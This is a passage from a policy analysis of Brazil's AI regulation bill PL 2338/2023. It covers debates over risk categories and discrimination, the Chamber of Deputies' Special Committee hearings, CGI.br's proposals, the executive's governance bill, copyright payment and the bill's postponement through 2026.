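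The 2 per cent limit weakens the point about fines. A company with R$10 million in annual revenue could pay at most R$200,000 for an infringement, which would hurt but is far less than R$50 million. Most duties also apply only to high-risk systems, and small companies would have priority in the sandboxes. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) went further in an article for *Folha de S.Paulo*, arguing that the purpose of regulation is to promote responsible innovation. Bruno Bioni teaches at the universities IDP and ESPM and directs Data Privacy Brasil. Laura Schertel Mendes, of IDP and the University of Brasília, was the Commission of Jurists' rapporteur, and Virgilio Almeida is associated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Two of the three had helped to shape the bill they were defending. Their reply doesn't remove the cost of an impact assessment, which nobody can estimate well until regulators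 decide what counts as an acceptable one.

Critics also argue that companies can't tell which risk category their systems fall into. Empresas & Negócios pointed out that the European Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk, while 33 per cent of European start-ups surveyed thought their products would be. It called the gap an exact measure of legal uncertainty. But the Commission's figure is a share of systems, not companies, and start-ups may work in high-risk fields more often than other developers. The gap could therefore exist even if every start-up had classified its products correctly.

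Article 13 of the Senate text bans systems that use people's traits or past behaviour to predict offences. Article 14 allows administrative authorities to use systems that predict offences by profiling individuals, but classifies them as high-risk. A tool that predicts which taxpayers will commit fraud seems to fit both descriptions, so it could be either banned or allowed subject to an assessment. The EU Act reduces this overlap by banning only crime predictions based *solely* on profiling or personality traits.

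Defenders of the high-risk list can reasonably answer that Article 15 lets regulators clarify it, and that a more rigid law would go out of date sooner. But regulators can't use Article 15 to remove a ban that Congress has passed. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) reads Article 13 as allowing bans to be added but not removed. On that reading, only Congress could fix the overlap.

In 2021 and 2022, much of the private sector wanted a law of general principles without risk categories. This would have avoided disputes over lists, but the courts would have had to decide what "fairness" required, and a company would have found out only after being sued. Zanatta and Rielli argued that such a law would be ineffective without specific rules for the most dangerous uses.

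### The case for: discrimination

The main argument for the bill is that AI can repeat existing discrimination on a large scale. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) cites biased credit models and wrongful arrests after facial recognition as examples. It argues that AI systems will perpetuate structural racism unless developers build transparency and diversity into them from the start.

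Brazilian law already prohibits discrimination, as an opponent could point out, but discrimination is hard to prove. A person refused a job or a benefit usually sees one decision, while bias shows up only across many. An impact assessment makes the company look for that pattern in advance, and the right to an explanation gives the person something to contest. Data protection law already lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that a human will carry it out.

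The Senate text protects people less well in the two areas the coalition used as examples. Credit scoring lost its place on the high-risk list, and police facial recognition got broad exceptions. In 2024, the coalition had already objected that the risk categories ignored violations that marginalised people in Brazil were suffering. Even well-run judicial authorisation would not prevent false matches. People can also deceive facial recognition by manipulating images, according to a presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados.

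### Whether the regulators could cope

Empresas & Negócios argued that Brazil had copied the European categories without the institutions needed to apply them. If regulators lack staff and expertise, honest companies wait for guidance while careless ones face little risk of inspection. The reply is that the SIA can build on existing oversight, since Anvisa already assesses medical devices and the Central Bank already supervises banks' models. CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, welcomed the decentralised design and the choice of the ANPD as coordinator.

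That reply is convincing for medicine and finance but much less so for recruitment software, which has no obvious regulator and would probably fall to the ANPD. The ANPD would have to handle these cases while writing rules on impact assessments and coordinating agencies that know their own industries better than it does. Xavier's point in JOTA about training applies here, because assigning these tasks to the ANPD in the bill doesn't by itself supply the people to do them.

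## The bill in the Chamber of Deputies, 2025 to December 2026

The Senate sent the AI bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. The Chamber held hearings that year and missed several target dates in 2026. As of early December 2026, it had not voted on the bill.

### The Special Committee and its hearings

Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, signed the act creating the Special Committee on 29 April 2025, according to Câmara dos Deputados. Its members ranged from Bia Kicis of the Liberal Party to Camila Jara of the Workers' Party. Luísa Canziani, of the centrist PSD, became chair. Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança* reported that Motta chose the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro of Progressistas, who had held the same role for Brazil's tax reform.

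The committee planned to work in three stages: hearings and seminars, then the rapporteur's report, then a debate and vote. In its *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), it also promised balanced panels with a range of views.

Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, counted twelve hearings between May and September 2025. The first only settled the work plan, so eleven had outside speakers. (There may have been one more, because a Chamber transcript records an extraordinary hearing on 10 September, a date missing from their list.) The three wrote for Data Privacy Brasil, whose director, Bruno Bioni, was one of the speakers. The speakers they list divide up as follows:

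| Subject | Hearings | Speakers | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts of AI and models of regulation | 2 | 13 | Business (5) |
| Fundamental rights | 1 | 7 | Business, civil society and academics (2 each) |
| Governance | 1 | 7 | Government (4) |
| National competitiveness | 1 | 6 | Business (4) |
| Infrastructure, incentives and sandboxes | 2 | 13 | Business (6) |
| Generative AI and copyright | 2 | 10 | Civil society (6) |
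| Public services and critical infrastructure | 2 | 15 | Government (7) |

On average, business provided 33.1 per cent of the speakers at a hearing, government 27.7 per cent and civil society 21.6 per cent. Rodrigues and colleagues put the academic share at 15 per cent, but their figures for each hearing average 17.6 per cent, which brings the total to 100.

The business share is probably too low because the telecoms association Conexis Brasil, the record companies' association Pró-Música Brasil and the book publishers' union SNEL were counted as civil society. Counting their three speakers as business would raise its share to about 38 per cent of everyone on the list. Four hearings had no civil society speaker, including the one on competitiveness and both on infrastructure, so the committee only partly kept its promise of balance.

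Rodrigues and colleagues also name six dominant topics: the balance between innovation and regulation, infrastructure and data centres, fundamental rights, copyright, digital sovereignty, and governance. They do not count how often each came up. Subjects that the Senate had not explored in depth included shared public computing and state-level AI policy.

Regional seminars began on 10 October. Canziani said they would look at successful uses of AI in Brazil, so they were less useful than the hearings for settling disputes over the text. Carneiro and Fernandes write in *Informação Técnica* that one took place in Fortaleza on 24 November. Rodrigues and colleagues expected the committee's final report in December 2025, but Ribeiro was still writing it six months later.

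### Proposals on the risk rules

Some speakers doubted that one definition of AI could work for every industry and preferred rules written sector by sector. Others thought "excessive risk" was too vague. One proposal compared a general-purpose model to an engine and a finished product to a car, with separate rules for each. The comparison explains why a model's developer can't be responsible for every way other companies use it. But a fault in an engine affects every car that has it, so the developer would still need some duties. The Senate text already partly takes this approach, with separate rules for general-purpose models.

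Business representatives also proposed a "safe harbour", under which regulators would presume that a company complied with the law if it followed international technical standards. Some public officials wanted lighter duties for small municipalities, and another proposal would treat AI in public services as high-risk only when it acts with a high degree of autonomy. That could leave a large gap, because a system that recommends cutting off someone's benefits formally has little autonomy, but an overworked official may approve every recommendation.

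The internet steering committee CGI.br asked for stricter rules in its technical note of March 2026. It argued that it makes no sense to base a law on risk and then let most companies decide whether to assess that risk. Its redraft of Article 12 would make the preliminary assessment compulsory, with a simpler version for small companies and low-impact systems. This would be a limited burden because the assessment can be a short check against the lists of banned and high-risk uses. Only high-risk systems would still need a full impact assessment.

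CGI.br also asked the deputies to:

- keep the high-risk list open, with public participation and time for companies to adapt when regulators add a use
- delete Article 77, so that regulators could consider content moderation systems under the AI law
- ban systems intended to produce sexual images of people without their consent
- let regulators ban a system if its developer repeatedly fails to prevent prohibited uses
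- remove crime prediction based on profiling from the high-risk list, which would end the overlap with the ban in Article 13

The proposal on repeated failures came from a case in January 2026, when critics said Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced abusive sexual images of women and children on a large scale. Article 13 mostly bans systems by their purpose, and CGI.br reasoned that nobody had designed Grok to produce such images. The Senate text requires developers to take measures against such misuse, but it doesn't ban the system if they fail to.

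CGI.br wanted to delete all four exceptions to the ban on police facial recognition. It cited a count of 495 active public security projects in December 2025, potentially covering 87 million people. It also described a system in Buenos Aires that was meant to find about 40,000 fugitives but was used to obtain personal information on about 10 million people. But CGI.br's redraft would let regulators create new exceptions for public security, subject to consultation and a specific law, so the police could regain some of the powers they would lose.

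### Data centres and incentives

Many speakers at the hearings wanted more data centres in Brazil so that the country would depend less on foreign computing. Others thought the environmental damage outweighed the benefits. Suggestions included public computing facilities for start-ups and spreading data centres across regions with surplus energy.

Ribeiro kept incentives for data centres, the largest of these questions, out of the AI bill. *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reports that he asked Congress in June to prioritise a separate bill on the incentives but ruled out adding them to his own text. This spared the AI bill a dispute over money but left deputies who cared mainly about investment with less to gain from passing it.

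### The executive's bill on the SIA

President Lula sent Congress a separate bill on AI governance on 8 December 2025. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025), prepared for the lawyers' institute IAB, reproduces the bill's text and the ministers' explanation of it. The ministers wrote that the executive needed to organise itself for the tasks that AI regulation would bring.

The legal reason was probably a flaw in the Senate text. Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the President may introduce bills that create executive bodies, and the courts also apply this rule to bills that give such bodies new duties. A senator introduced PL 2338/2023, which assigns extensive work to the ANPD. A court could later strike down those parts, even if the President had signed them. CGI.br described the executive's bill, PL 6.237/2025, as a way to fix this possible defect.

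In the Senate text, the ANPD coordinates the SIA. The executive's bill would place a new council, the CBIA, above it, made up of the head of the ANPD and the heads of up to five ministries. The council would approve guidelines that the ANPD and the sector regulators would have to implement, and could ask them to consider updating the high-risk list. Ministers could use the council to settle disagreements between regulators, but they would also gain influence over agencies that are supposed to be somewhat independent of the government.

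Other provisions address questions raised at the hearings. Some speakers had wanted a new AI regulator because they feared overloading the ANPD, while others thought using existing agencies would be cheaper and safer. The executive chose existing agencies and gave the ANPD full powers over any activity without its own regulator. Before classifying another use as high-risk, a regulator would have to analyse the impact of the change and hear from the industries and people affected. The competition authority, Cade, could order developers of high-risk systems to open their training data when it had concrete signs of an economic offence.

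The executive's bill has no list of high-risk uses and sets no fines, so it could not replace PL 2338/2023. If Congress passed only the executive's bill, Brazil would have a system of regulators with very little AI law to enforce.

### Who should pay for journalism and other works

A chapter of the Senate text would make developers pay for protected works they use in training. At the hearings, publishers and cultural groups defended this chapter. Most of the technology companies replied that they couldn't obtain licences in advance for so much material. They preferred an electronic opt-out, collective payment, or payment based on what an AI system produces.

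Suppose a developer copies a news site's archive to train a chatbot, which then answers questions about court rulings for several years. Under the Senate's approach, the developer owes the publisher for using the archive in training. If payment depends on output, the publisher earns money only when the chatbot's commercial answers use its work. Someone then has to identify those answers, which is feasible when the chatbot looks up an article and links to it, but much harder when the answer draws on patterns learned from millions of texts.

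The opt-out would rely on robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website that automated programs should not collect. It is cheap and would suit a publisher that only wants to keep developers from collecting its articles. But it wouldn't get publishers paid for articles that developers have already copied, and it doesn't control copies on other sites.

The list by Rodrigues and colleagues includes music and book groups but no news publisher or newspaper association. Journalism got more attention on 3 August 2026, when Congress's Social Communication Council, an advisory body on the media, debated the bill. The council discussed whether to pay journalists and other content producers for material that AI tools use, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026).

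JOTA has a direct interest in the outcome because a right to payment could bring it new income, while an opt-out would make it responsible for protecting its own site. Developers can easily collect its free articles, but its paid analysis is more valuable and harder to reach.

### Postponement and the October election

In early June 2026, Motta said he would work for the committee to approve a text by 9 June and for the full Chamber to vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro had not finished his report, and Motta wanted to align the text with the Senate first, as O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026) reported.

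By mid-July, the vote had been postponed until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described the result for companies as a regulatory vacuum. That overstates the gap, since data protection and consumer law still applied, and Startupi also reported that the electoral court had imposed strict AI rules for the campaign. Ribeiro was still promoting Brazil's place in the digital economy while campaigning in August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

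In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Opponents of early regulation could also reasonably ask why Brazil should hurry if Europe needed more time. Supporters could answer that Europe was delaying parts of a law it already had. In June, Motta cited Ribeiro's unfinished report and the Senate as his reasons, so there is no direct evidence that the European proposal affected the Chamber's decision.

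Senado Notícias reported on 1 October 2026 that the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other bills attached. This is the latest dated official account of the bill's position. News searches for November and early December found no report from Ribeiro, no new draft and no vote. By early December the Chamber had finished voting on a separate bill about competition in digital markets, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, but that vote did not change the AI bill's position.

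The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, the bill will survive because it came from the Senate, but the Special Committee will not. If the committee doesn't finish by then, the new Chamber will have to set up another or bring the bill to a vote some other way.

CGI.br had anticipated a sudden vote and, in its *Nota pública sobre o atual debate em torno da regulação*, asked the Chamber to leave enough time between the publication of Ribeiro's text and the final vote for people to study it. The request matters more as less time remains, because an agreement between party leaders could move the bill very quickly.

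### What JOTA published in 2025 and 2026

Most of JOTA's openly available articles on AI policy from these two years are opinion pieces. The news reports of the June postponement cited above come from other outlets, although JOTA's reporters may well have covered it for PRO subscribers.

Four opinion pieces appeared in 2026 after the vote was delayed: Raphael Albino's on 29 August, Ana Frazão's on 17 September, Fábio Correa Xavier's on 12 October and Nina da Hora's on 8 November.

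Albino argued that Brazil should draw on foreign models without copying them. Speakers at the hearings had disagreed on this question, with some wanting Brazil to adopt foreign models and others wanting a national one. His position could support very different laws. A deputy could use it to defend Brazilian additions such as payment for training data, or to argue for dropping risk categories that resemble Europe's. Xavier's argument for going beyond regulation is also broad enough to fit Ribeiro's decision to leave data centre incentives to another bill.

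Frazão was the furthest from those arguing for lighter rules. She wanted AI development to slow down and pointed to a recent and unexpected consensus on containing AI's serious risks. Da Hora was more concerned with coordination. JOTA ran her article under the label "Lula's promise" and tagged it with Brazil's data protection law, its internet law and its 2025 law on children online, which are probably among the existing laws she had in mind.

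None of the four headlines endorses the Senate text or calls for Congress to weaken it. Other publications carried clearer arguments over the text. In *Folha de S.Paulo* in July 2025, Bioni and colleagues defended the bill and presented AI regulation as a matter of national sovereignty. In May 2026, *Empresas & Negócios* warned that the Senate text could create unpredictability instead of the predictability it promised.

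Several people who have written for JOTA also spoke to the committee. Da Hora appeared on 17 June 2025, and Juliano Maranhão, who had written for JOTA about copyright, appeared on 2 September. Emanuella Ribeiro of the children's rights group Instituto Alana spoke on 8 July. In its March 2026 note, CGI.br cited a JOTA article she had co-written in June 2024 on how the bill protects children. JOTA's opinion pages therefore gave readers some access to the people advising Congress, but readers would have to check the committee's records to know which authors had that role.
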